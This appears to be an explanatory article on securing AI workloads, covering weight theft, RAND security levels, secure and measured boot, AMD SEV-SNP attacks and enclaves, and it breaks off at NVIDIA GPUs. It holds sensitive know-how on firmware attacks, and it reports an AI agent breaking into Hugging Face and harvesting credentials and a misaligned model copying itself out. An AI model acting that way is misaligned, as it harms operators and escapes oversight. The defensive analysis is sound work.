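# Layered security for AI workloads, from edge devices to the cloud

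## What an AI workload has to protect, and from whom

Layered security means protecting a system with several kinds of defence, so that an attacker who gets past one still has to defeat the next. An AI workload is any job that trains a model or runs a trained one to answer requests (inference). Such workloads are hard to protect. Their most valuable part is the model weights, a file of numbers learned in training that anyone with a copy can run. The weights have to stay unencrypted in a machine's memory for as long as the service is up, and the machine often belongs to someone other than their owner.

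Every such machine runs software in layers. Firmware is the software on a chip or board that runs before and beneath everything else. Above it, the operating system shares out memory, storage and processor time among programs. Data centre machines often also have a hypervisor, which lets one physical machine run several virtual machines, simulated computers that each have their own operating system. A container is lighter than a virtual machine. It packages a program with the files it needs and shares the core of one operating system with other containers. Most of the arithmetic happens on an accelerator, a chip for the large matrix multiplications inside a neural network. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the common kind in data centres, while phones and cameras carry small low-power ones. Whoever controls a lower layer can read and change whatever runs above it, unless the hardware prevents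 this.

### From the training cluster to the car

Suppose a company trains a language model in its own cluster, offers it to customers from rented cloud servers, and later puts a compressed version into shop tills and cars.

The company's cluster holds its training data and a growing number of checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained weights that let a run resume after a hardware failure. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, lists data theft, model theft and data poisoning as the major threats in the cluster. Poisoning means altering the data so that the finished model misbehaves.

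The model's weights are the most important thing to protect. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, they condense the data, engineering and computing that went into the model. The computing reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing to run it. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent for about 750 words. Nobody then monitors or restricts how the thief uses the model. The defender's one natural advantage is that a leading model's weights run to terabytes, so their transfer is easier to notice or block than a leaked memo.

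Once the model moves to the cloud, the company has to protect other people's secrets as well as its own. Users send in contracts, medical notes and source code, and the model may draw on a customer's databases to answer a request. Operators often have to log requests and responses for security and audit, so a conversation that a user thinks is temporary can stay in the logs long afterward.

An AI workload also has to protect its credentials, the passwords, tokens and keys that people and programs use to prove who they are. Attackers steal them to gain access to other systems. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for the public, describes a recent case in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A malicious dataset got its own code to run on a server that processed datasets. The intruder then collected cloud and cluster credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a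 weekend, reaching a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models. The intruder was an AI agent, and according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI later admitted that its own models had broken in during a security test. Credentials can also be misused without leaving their rightful holder's company. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model.

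The till and the car are edge devices, machines that run a model near the source of the data and outside the provider's data centre. The assets are nearly the same as in the data centre, but an attacker can buy the device and work on it in private for months. The device holds the model's weights, whatever its camera or microphone captures, and the credentials it uses to report to its maker. Tampering worries the maker as much as theft, because someone who replaces the model file in a car changes how the car interprets the road.

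### Stored, moving and in use

Security engineers sort data by what is happening to it. Data at rest is stored on a disk, data in transit crosses a network, and data in use is in memory while a processor works on it.

Encryption is the standard protection for stored and moving data. It scrambles the data with a secret number called an encryption key, and nobody can unscramble the data without that key. Hashes and digital signatures help detect alteration. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different fingerprint. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given file, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A car maker can therefore sign the hash of an approved model file, and software in the car can reject any file that fails the check.

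None of this covers the moment of computation. Take a clinic that sends a patient's note to a model in the cloud:

1. The clinic's computer encrypts the note, and an eavesdropper on the network sees only noise.
2. The server decrypts the note and puts the plain text in memory.
3. The accelerator turns the text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, which are also in plain form.
4. The server encrypts the answer and sends it back.

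The third step needs the actual values of both the input and the weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on numbers that stay encrypted throughout, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. Ordinary encryption therefore can't protect the input or the weights during this step. The clinic's note may be exposed for seconds, but the weights stay loaded between requests, so they are exposed for as long as the service runs. During that time, whoever controls the operating system or the hypervisor can in principle copy them out. To prevent this, chip makers have developed the enclave, a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operating system, hypervisor and operator cannot read.

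Encryption of stored and moving data also weakens over time. Foreign intelligence services may already be collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 of a significant threat to encryption from undisclosed discoveries by AI companies, although American officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread. The harm depends on how long the data stays valuable or sensitive. A model's weights lose value each year as newer models overtake it, but a patient's records stay sensitive for life.

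### Three parties to one request

An inference request usually involves three parties. The model owner trained or adapted the model, the data owner supplies the input and receives the output, and the infrastructure operator runs the machines. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* calls their position a "trust dilemma". NVIDIA sells hardware meant to resolve this dilemma, so it has an interest in making it sound pressing, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe much the same conflict.

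The model owner fears that an administrator at the cloud operator will copy the weights out of memory, or that a customer will extract them. The data owner fears that an administrator will copy its data the same way, and that the model owner might keep the prompts or use them for something else. It also wants proof that the program reading its data is the promised model. The operator has to run code from strangers, and a tenant, a customer whose workloads share hardware with those of others, might break out of a container or virtual machine into the host. The operator also gains commercially if it can show the other two that it is unable to see their secrets, since a promise not to look is hard for an outsider to check.

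Sometimes one organisation fills two of these roles, which changes who is at risk from whom. A hospital that runs a vendor's model on its own servers is both data owner and operator. Its patients' records never leave the building, and the party at risk is now the vendor, whose weights are on a machine the customer controls. The car is a stronger example of this. At the other extreme, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may want to deny its own staff direct access to the weights, starting on the first day of training.

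### How strong an attacker

How much protection an AI workload needs depends on who is attacking it. RAND's 2024 report, now the usual yardstick, lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at model weights. They fall into nine categories that range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampering by suppliers and armed break-in. A layer of security helps only if it is on the path the attacker takes, so strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a thief can take a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights however well the company guards the original.

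RAND then sorts attacks into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) and defines a security level (SL) to match each.

| Capacity | Typical attacker | Rough size of one operation | What the matching level should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with some security skill, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 likely stops such attempts |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 likely stops most of them |
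| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer means but real access | SL3 likely stops them |
| OC4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | SL4 likely stops most of them |
| OC5 | Top state, top-priority operation | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them |

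Operational capacity (OC) levels rate an operation rather than the group behind it, so a skilled hacking group counts as OC2 when it spreads low-priority attacks across many victims and higher when it concentrates on one.

Each level includes the measures of those below it. SL1 amounts to competent use of commercial cloud services. SL2 applies good industry practice everywhere and keeps weights on servers and off laptops, but its threat model leaves out insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 addresses insiders by letting fewer people access the weights, and only through software that makes copying hard. At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software alone at the critical points and asks for hardware limits on how fast data can leave, along with enclaves for data in use. SL5 keeps weights on a completely isolated network, except where the model is serving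 users. RAND also asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so protection at these levels depends on how independent the layers are.

All this rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed about 30 specialists and condensed their opinions into rough scores for how feasible each attack is. For example, the press release for the report says an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 percent chance (RAND, 2024). The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Given this disagreement, an SL5 label is better evidence of which attacker the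 designer had in mind than of whether the system would stop that attacker.

The scale also leaves out tampering with the model or its training data, since it covers only theft. It measures attackers' resources in people, months and dollars, which looks dated after an AI agent left more than 17,000 events in Hugging Face's logs. The threat can also start inside the company. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) classes a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat.

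Companies and assessors still use the scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety policy, which sets its protection "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2". In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and believed no leading developer had reached the required level.

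SL3 looks achievable with enough effort. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls that a company could put in place within six to 12 months. Whether SL5 is achievable is harder to judge. In 2024 RAND called it "currently not possible", but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that builders could construct SL5 facilities today with proven technology. That conclusion covers only sites dedicated to running finished models, with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. A company that trains and studies new models every week could not work under those restrictions.

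Even perfect security for a model's weights doesn't protect the know-how used to create them. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consider this know-how harder to protect because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A company can confine a weight file to a few servers, but someone who overhears a phone call could learn an idea as important as the attention mechanism in today's language models.

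Designers defend against these attackers by combining keys and start-up checks in the chip, enclaves, signed proof of what a machine is running, records of where code and model files came from, isolation between tenants, network zones, and cloud rules about who may do what. Every layer depends on assumptions, such as that nobody has extracted a chip key or bribed an administrator. Assessing a layer therefore means identifying what it assumes and what happens to the weights and data if the assumption is false.

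## Hardware roots of trust and verified start-up

A computer's working memory is empty when the power comes on, so the processor fetches its first instructions from other storage, and that code decides what loads next. An attacker who replaces it can run code beneath the operating system, the hypervisor and any security software running on them. Designers therefore store the start of the boot sequence in hardware that software can't rewrite.

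The hardware root of trust usually consists of a fixed key and fixed start-up code. Every later check relies on it, and nothing else checks it, so a mistake there goes uncaught. For this reason, *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a NIST guide written with engineers from several chip and server makers, advises keeping the root as small as possible.

### From fixed code to the operating system

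AMD's EPYC server processors are a useful example because outside researchers have analyzed their start-up sequence. Each contains the AMD Secure Processor, a small ARM processor on the same piece of silicon. It runs its own firmware and starts before the main cores do, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP*. The sequence below follows Shen and Qin's (2026) analysis in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* up to the point where the main cores take over.

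1. The Secure Processor runs its boot ROM, code that AMD fixes in the silicon at manufacture and that nobody can change afterwards.
2. The boot ROM reads a public key from a flash memory chip on the motherboard and compares the key's hash with a hash stored in the ROM. If they match, the key is AMD's.
3. The boot ROM copies a boot loader from the same flash chip, checks its signature with that key, and runs it.
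4. The boot loader checks and loads the modules that set up the hardware, including the memory, and then the firmware that manages enclaves.
5. The main cores start and run the motherboard's own firmware, which modern servers call UEFI and older ones called BIOS.
6. UEFI checks the operating system's boot loader, which in turn checks the core of the operating system or the hypervisor.

In a chain of trust, each piece of code checks the next before handing over control. Bartock and colleagues describe extending the chain to individual devices and files, which could include model weights.

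On many servers, the chain has a gap at the fifth step. The Secure Processor checks the motherboard firmware only if the server's maker has turned on Platform Secure Boot, which permanently ties the processor to that maker's signing key. Shen and Qin report that most motherboard makers leave it off. Such a server can start its Secure Processor correctly and then run whatever UEFI code is in the flash chip.

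### Refusing code and recording it

A machine can check the next piece of code in two ways. Under secure boot, it verifies a signature and does not run code that fails. Under measured boot, it computes a hash of the code, called a measurement, stores it somewhere safe, and runs the code whatever the hash is.

Secure boot acts immediately and needs no outside help, but it checks only whether an approved party signed the code. It accepts an old version with a known vulnerability, and anything signed with a stolen key. Measured boot identifies exactly which code ran but doesn't stop any of it. It becomes useful when someone compares the measurements with approved values and withholds something, such as a decryption key, if they differ. Many machines use both. Some also have automatic recovery, which restores a known good copy of the firmware after a failed check.

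The usual place to store measurements is a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip specified in TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019). TCG is the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. The TPM holds measurements in platform configuration registers. Software can't write a chosen value into one of the start-up registers. It can only extend the register, which follows this rule:

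new register = hash(old register followed by measurement)

The registers return to their starting value only when the machine restarts.

To see what the rule achieves, suppose a simplified hash multiplies the old register value by 7, adds the measurement, and keeps the last two digits. The register starts at 0, and the measurements are 41 for the motherboard firmware, 17 for the boot loader and 62 for the operating system.

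| What the machine measures | After one item | After two items | After three items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware (41), boot loader (17), operating system (62) | 41 | 4 | 90 |
| The same, but with an altered boot loader (18) | 41 | 5 | 97 |
| The original items, with the operating system before the boot loader | 41 | 49 | 60 |

The altered boot loader changes the second value, and because each result feeds into the next, the final value changes too. Order also affects the final value, because the multiplication treats earlier measurements differently from later ones, whereas a plain sum of the three would be 120 in any order. Detecting a change in order is useful because the same components can behave differently when they load in a different sequence.

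The firmware measures the altered boot loader before it runs, so the boot loader can't keep its own measurement out of the register. It could still report a false measurement for the operating system, and with the toy hash that would be enough to conceal the change. If it reported 55 instead of 62, the register would finish at 90, the same value as after an unaltered start-up. A real TPM uses a hash such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a way to find a measurement that would make the register end at a chosen value.

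If an attacker replaces the code that takes the first measurement, the replacement can send the TPM all the approved values and then run different code. The code that takes the first measurement therefore has to be part of the root of trust. Bartock and colleagues separate the root into a part that verifies the first component and a part that measures it, and they warn that an attacker can overwrite a root built only in firmware.

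### Where roots of trust sit

The TPM stores measurements, generates keys that are unique to the chip, and uses their private halves only internally. It does not start or stop the machine. Traditionally it is a separate chip on the motherboard. Many processors instead run it as a program inside their own security processor, which removes the need for a separate chip but exposes the TPM to the security processor's weaknesses. Shen and Qin cite earlier work in which researchers broke such built-in TPMs in consumer processors by disturbing the voltage.

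Security processors inside server CPUs, like AMD's, can start before the main cores, hold the keys that encrypt each protected virtual machine's memory, and sign attestation reports, which describe what the machine is running. Even a hypervisor with full control of the main cores can't read the AMD Secure Processor's internal state.

An accelerator needs its own root of trust, because a GPU loads its own firmware and a check on the server's CPU doesn't cover it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the chip runs only firmware that its maker has signed. The chip also holds a private key for signing information about itself, and the maker keeps a list of the matching public keys. The proposal uses these features to make AI chips stop working without a valid licence, so the attacker in its threat model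 is the chip's owner.

Some server boards add another chip that checks the contents of the flash memory before the main processor starts, and can restore a clean copy. Intel's Platform Firmware Resilience is one example. In a phone, the main chip contains the fixed start-up code, and there is often also a secure element, a small separate chip that holds keys and does calculations with them so that the keys never enter the phone's main memory. The secure element protects the keys even if an attacker takes over the phone's operating system, but it doesn't by itself protect a model that runs on the main chip.

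### Firmware and the management controller

Nearly every server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate processor on the motherboard that lets administrators manage the machine remotely. It has its own software and network connection, and it works even when the main operating system is not running. According to Guo and Tomlinson, a BMC can switch the server off and on, change firmware settings, install firmware updates and control how the machine starts.

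The baseboard management controller (BMC) operates below the operating system. An operating system administrator can decide which programs run, but the BMC can rewrite the flash chip that holds the code the server runs before the operating system loads. It can do this while the server is off, when no security software is running to detect the change. Shen and Qin used the BMC on their test server to install altered firmware.

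Guo and Tomlinson list weaknesses that researchers have found in these controllers, including leaked credentials, badly protected remote interfaces that give full control, and flaws that let an intruder cross from the controller to the server itself. According to the NIST draft, attackers in an AI data centre could plant code in UEFI firmware by compromising the BMC or by renting a whole physical server, which gives them full access to the machine. Code planted by a renter could affect the next tenant, who gets the same hardware.

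Malicious code in motherboard firmware is hard to remove because it survives reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. LoJax, malware discovered in 2018, worked this way and was invisible to ordinary scans. Bartock and colleagues add that recovering from such an attack often means rebuilding or replacing servers one by one, which can take weeks. Attackers can also hide code in network cards, storage controllers and GPUs, which run their own firmware with high privileges.

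A working chain of trust limits the damage an attacker can do by altering UEFI firmware. Secure boot that starts in the processor rejects the altered firmware, and measured boot records a different value in the TPM. Neither helps if the server's manufacturer left the secure boot check disabled and its owner never inspects the measurements.

### Old firmware with a valid signature

A firmware signature stays valid after someone finds a vulnerability in the code. An attacker who can write to the flash chip can therefore carry out a rollback attack, installing an older version that the maker signed and exploiting its vulnerability.

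The most direct defence against reinstalling old, vulnerable firmware is a version counter inside the chip that can only go up, which *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* calls a ratchet. The chip refuses any firmware older than the stored minimum, and each security update raises that minimum. This works well in new chips because the factory can set the counter. For chips already sold, the proposal has to rely on owners to raise it themselves, and an owner who wants to exploit an old vulnerability has a strong incentive not to.

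AMD chose a different defence for SEV-SNP, its technology for running a whole virtual machine as an enclave. Old firmware may still run, but it can't sign reports as if it were new. The earlier versions, SEV and SEV-ES, lacked this protection because each processor had one signing key for life. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (Buhren, Werling and Seifert, 2019) showed that an attacker could install vulnerable firmware on any EPYC processor of the time and extract this key, which stayed valid even after AMD fixed the firmware.

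SEV-SNP replaced the lifelong key with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which depends on the firmware version. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues (2021) worked out the exact derivation in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*. It begins with a secret seed unique to each chip. AMD stores the seed in fuses, tiny links that the factory burns to record ones and zeros permanently. Firmware has a security version number v between 0 and 255. At start-up, the boot ROM applies the SHA-384 hash to the seed 255 − v times.

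Version 10 takes 245 hashes, and version 9 takes 246. Anyone who holds the value for version 10 can hash it once more to get the value for version 9. Going from 9 to 10 would require inverting SHA-384, which nobody knows how to do. Newer firmware can therefore compute the keys of older firmware, but not vice versa.

Asad and colleagues explain that AMD intentionally lets a machine keep signing with its older key after an update, because AMD's servers need time to issue certificates for the new key.

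The full calculation covers four pieces of software: the Secure Processor's boot loader, its operating system, the SEV firmware and the main cores' microcode (the low-level code that controls how they execute instructions). Each has its own version number and its own run of hashes. Between runs, the firmware puts eight zero bytes in front of the current value and hashes it again, so that a value from one component's run can't be used in place of one from another's. The last result produces the signing key.

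In its 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP, AMD wrote that this construction ensures "a given TCB version cannot fake being a newer TCB". The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. AMD's statement is mathematically sound as long as nobody obtains the seed. Version 255 would need no hashes, so anyone with the seed could derive the key for every version AMD will ever release. The boot ROM therefore passes on only hashed values, then sets a latch that blocks further reads of the fuses until the next power cycle.

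### How attackers reached the seed

Buhren, Jacob and colleagues had earlier attacked AMD's Secure Processor using physical access to the machine. They attached a cheap microcontroller to the motherboard and made the processor's supply voltage dip just as the boot ROM was checking a signature. On a third-generation EPYC processor, only about one in 775 attempts succeeded, but the equipment retried automatically about every three seconds, and the average wait was 46.5 minutes. The boot ROM then accepted the researchers' own firmware, which they had labelled version 255, and passed it the values they needed to compute the key for every firmware version.

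AMD's security model for SEV-SNP excludes attacks of this kind because they require the operator to open the server. That exclusion is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker can buy any processor of the right type, extract its secret at home, and sign false reports with it without touching the customer's server.

In 2026 Shen and Qin removed the need for physical tampering when attacking EPYC Milan, the third EPYC generation and the first to support SEV-SNP. Their attack has two parts, each exploiting a separate flaw.

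The first flaw is in how the Milan boot ROM handles encrypted firmware. The signature covers the encrypted firmware file rather than the decrypted instructions. If an attacker can change the decryption key, a file with a valid signature decrypts to different instructions. A further check guards the key, but it relies on a secret that is the same in every Milan processor, so extracting that secret from one chip defeats the check on all of them. Shen and Qin used the resulting attack, which they call MilanLaunchy, to run their own code on the Secure Processor while the server started normally.

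AMD had already disclosed the flaw in 2021, without technical details. The company stopped shipping encrypted firmware and raised the version number. Milan's boot ROM has no counter that rejects old boot loaders, so an attacker could still install the flawed version, but the chip would then derive only the key for that old version, as AMD designed it to.

The second flaw, which Shen and Qin named BadFuse, undid this. AMD had locked the secret fuses against reading but not against writing. A separate circuit burns the fuses, and the boot loader needs it so that server makers can set up Platform Secure Boot. On Milan, that circuit also accepted writes to the fuses that hold the seed.

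An attacker who can burn the fuses that store a chip's secret seed can also read the seed, because a fuse can change only from 0 to 1. If burning a fuse changes the key that the chip derives at the next start, the bit was 0; otherwise it was already 1. Repeating this for all 256 bits reveals the seed. Every bit on the chip is then a 1, but the attacker has a copy of the original seed, which is the one AMD's certificates match. The chip's design included an error check that would have caught such changes, but AMD had left it disabled.

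Shen and Qin also found a shorter method. The fuses have room for the hash of an alternative root key, which the boot ROM accepts in place of AMD's. The researchers could write the hash of their own key there, sign their own firmware as version 255, and get the same values as in the voltage attack. With either method, an attacker can forge a report for any firmware version, including future ones.

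### AMD's response and the processors affected

Shen and Qin told AMD about the loader attack in January 2026 and about the fuse attack in April. They reproduce AMD's reply to the second disclosure, in which an internal expert saw no need for action because the attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which relies on a known flaw. In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), a security brief published on 12 May, AMD calls MilanLaunchy "legacy" and says it is impossible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. The brief does not mention the seed.

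The reply is hard to accept. Modern firmware blocks MilanLaunchy, but SEV-SNP is meant to protect customers from a hostile host, and the host chooses which firmware to install. AMD's 2021 fix made old firmware recognisable by its key, but an attacker who has the seed can make old firmware sign as the new version, which defeats the fix. The attack does depend on MilanLaunchy, but this offers little protection on a chip where MilanLaunchy is always available.

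Shen and Qin demonstrated the full attack on one Milan model, the EPYC 7413. AMD's brief lists the EPYC 7003 series (Milan), its embedded version and the Threadripper PRO 59x5 WX workstation processors as subject to the loader attack. The Threadripper processors share the flawed boot ROM but have no versioned key. AMD offers no firmware fix for them and recommends blocking unauthorised changes to the flash chip. Someone could plant code on such a machine before selling it, and it would start up normally for its new owner.

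The later Zen 4 and Zen 5 generations add a signed hash of the decrypted firmware, which closes the loader flaw. Shen and Qin did not show whether those chips' fuses also accept writes. If they do, an attacker would still need another way to run code on the Secure Processor. The two EPYC generations before Milan never had versioned keys. Their keys are fixed for the life of the chip, and the 2021 voltage attack extracted them.

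### Flaws that an update can't remove

Bartock and colleagues note in their guide that a fixed root may be impossible to patch. Neither attackers nor the manufacturer can alter the boot ROM. The faulty check will therefore remain in every Milan processor already sold, and a chip whose seed has leaked has no way to get a new one that would match AMD's existing certificates.

Later software can sometimes compensate for a flaw in read-only code. AMD's *AMD SEV Confidential Computing Vulnerability* (2025) describes a faulty signature check in the read-only code that loads microcode into the main cores. AMD released new microcode and, for some machines, new SEV firmware, and customers can check the attestation report to confirm that the fix is in place. That confirmation depends on the secret behind the report, so an attacker with the Milan seed could forge it too.

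Shen and Qin recommend hardware write protection for secret fuses, compulsory error checks, and no alternative root keys on processors that support SEV-SNP. They and the 2021 researchers also suggest deriving the signing key from a hash of the firmware itself instead of its version number. An attacker's firmware would then produce a key unique to it, whatever its version label, which would have defeated the trick of labelling malicious code as version 255. This change wouldn't have stopped the bit-by-bit recovery of the seed, so write protection would still be necessary. Another drawback is that every harmless update would change the key, and newer firmware could no longer sign with an older version's key.

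None of this fixes Milan servers already in data centres. But AMD's certificates identify the processor generation, so a model owner who rents machines can send weights only to generations later than Milan.

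## Enclaves on processors and AI accelerators

Verified start-up controls which software a machine begins with, but it doesn't stop that software from reading everything in memory, including a model's weights. An enclave does, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic define it by three properties:

1. Hardware makes its memory inaccessible to other software, including the core of the operating system.
2. Debugging features such as breakpoints, traces and performance counters don't work inside it. Otherwise an administrator could pause the program and inspect what it was working on.
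3. It can produce a signed proof of the code it is running. Otherwise an operator could run an ordinary program and call it an enclave.

Software alone can't enforce this isolation, because one kernel module can disable a protection that another module set up. Even with hardware enforcement, an enclave doesn't guarantee availability, because the operator still supplies the power and processor time and can stop the program at any moment.

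### From part of a program to a whole virtual machine

Enclave designs differ mainly in how much software they put inside the protected area, all of which belongs to the trusted computing base.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects part of a single program in an enclave that excludes the operating system. Developers originally had to split their programs by hand into protected and unprotected parts. Now they can use a library operating system such as Gramine, a thin layer inside the enclave that handles most requests the program would normally make to the operating system. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues ran language models this way in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) and found SGX awkward for complex workloads, partly because a request that Gramine only partly supports can slow the program considerably.

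Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. An ordinary Linux system and standard AI software run inside it unchanged, which is why Chrapek and colleagues found TDX much easier to use. But the user then has to trust a full operating system and all its background services, and set up disk encryption separately.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers Nitro Enclaves, in which Amazon's hypervisor sets aside some of the processor cores and memory of a customer's virtual machine for a smaller, isolated one. The smaller machine can communicate only with the original, and the customer's own administrators can't look inside it. This protects customers from their own staff and from intruders in their systems, but they still have to trust Amazon, whose hypervisor enforces the isolation. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, Amazon's service terms promise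 that its operators have no access, and a third party has reviewed the design.

| Form | What it isolates | What has to work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | That code, a thin library operating system, Intel's processor |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | A full operating system and its services, Intel's TDX module, Intel's processor |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | A full operating system and its services, the Secure Processor's firmware, AMD's processor |
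| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A small virtual machine split off from a customer's own | The software in the enclave, Amazon's hypervisor and hardware |

SGX has the smallest trusted computing base, but operators of large models can rarely use it. The confidential mode of NVIDIA's GPUs requires a processor with TDX or AMD's SEV, preferably SEV-SNP (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

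### How SEV-SNP keeps the hypervisor out

When a virtual machine starts under SEV-SNP, the AMD Secure Processor generates a random encryption key for it and loads the key into the memory controller, the part of the processor that moves data to and from the memory chips. Every memory access carries a number that identifies the virtual machine, and the controller uses that number to pick the key. Data is unencrypted in the processor's caches, and the controller encrypts it before sending it to the memory chips. The hypervisor can copy the virtual machine's memory but gets only ciphertext. SEV-SNP also encrypts the processor's registers whenever the virtual machine pauses.

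The encryption depends on the data's physical address, so a block of ciphertext copied to another address decrypts to garbage. But writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. Asad and colleagues describe how a hypervisor could watch for these repeats and infer what the virtual machine was doing. Newer AMD processors can also hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor.

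Encryption doesn't stop the hypervisor from changing which memory the virtual machine sees. The hypervisor keeps the map from the virtual machine's page numbers to physical pages of memory, which are usually 4 kilobytes each. It could point an address at a different page or restore an old copy of a page without decrypting anything. An old copy could bring back a password that the owner had since changed.

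SEV-SNP prevents such manipulation with the Reverse Map Table, which has an entry for each physical page of memory. The entry records which virtual machine (VM) owns the page, the address at which the VM should see it, and whether the VM has accepted it. The processor checks the entry whenever a VM uses its private memory and whenever the hypervisor tries to write to a page. The hypervisor can assign a page to a VM, but doing so always clears the "accepted" mark, which only the VM can set again.

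Suppose a virtual machine stores a list of authorised users in its page 7, which the hypervisor has mapped to physical page 412. The hypervisor then tries to substitute physical page 958.

| Step | Where the map sends page 7 | Entry for that physical page |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine accepts page 412 and writes its list | 412 | This machine, page 7, accepted |
| The hypervisor assigns page 958 to the same machine, also as page 7 | 412 | This machine, page 7, accepted |
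| The hypervisor changes the map | 958 | This machine, page 7, not accepted |
| The virtual machine reads page 7 | 958 | The check fails and the processor raises an exception |

The virtual machine had already accepted page 7, so the hypervisor must have swapped the underlying memory to cause the exception. The virtual machine should then shut down. If it accepted the new page instead, the hypervisor would have two accepted pages for one address and could switch between them. The protection therefore depends partly on the software inside the virtual machine, which must never accept the same address twice.

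The table also stops other attacks. If the hypervisor points page 8 at physical page 412 as well, the check fails because the entry lists page 7. If the hypervisor tries to overwrite page 412 with old ciphertext, the processor blocks the write. To get around that, the hypervisor would have to reassign the page, which clears the mark.

Intel TDX offers similar protection but uses the TDX module to manage the map of private memory. This module is a program signed by Intel that runs in a protected mode of the processor, and the hypervisor has to call it to add or remove private pages.

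Neither technology helps if the software inside the virtual machine has a security flaw.

### Why the accelerator needs protection too

A CPU enclave protects data in the processor and in the enclave's private memory. A GPU is a separate device on the PCIe bus, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on cards. The processor blocks the GPU from reading the enclave's private memory, as it does a network card. The enclave can give a network card encrypted data to pass on, but a GPU needs unencrypted numbers to multiply. On an ordinary GPU, the host's administrators can read its memory over the PCIe bus, so model weights would lose their protection on arrival.

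A small model can run without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 entirely inside enclaves on Intel server processors with built-in units for matrix arithmetic. Throughput was about 5 to 6 percent lower under SGX and 6 to 11 percent lower under TDX than on the same server without an enclave. Intel supplied hardware for the study. For small batches (few requests at once), a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token (word fragment). At a batch size of 128, the CPU was no longer cheaper. The 70-billion-parameter version needed two processors and was too slow to meet the researchers' target of 200 milliseconds per word.

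Larger models need an accelerator inside the protected boundary, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include one. The first is native support, where the accelerator has its own isolated memory, decrypts what it receives, disables debugging and proves what it is running. In the stricter version, only the accelerator can use the decryption key and the host passes along data it can't read, so no CPU enclave is needed. In the other version, which NVIDIA's GPUs use, a CPU enclave decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the accelerator.

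The second way is to attach an ordinary accelerator to a CPU enclave and use the processor or hypervisor to block all other software from accessing it. Data crosses the connection between the enclave and the accelerator unencrypted, so anyone who can tap that connection can read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight" and say it needs further measures, such as disabling the accelerator's debugging features. It makes most sense for accelerators without confidential features, at sites where the owner controls physical access.

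### How weights reach an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA introduced its confidential mode with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and extended it in the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. Much of the software is closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works on an H100 by intercepting traffic between the drivers and the chip. Weights take the following path:

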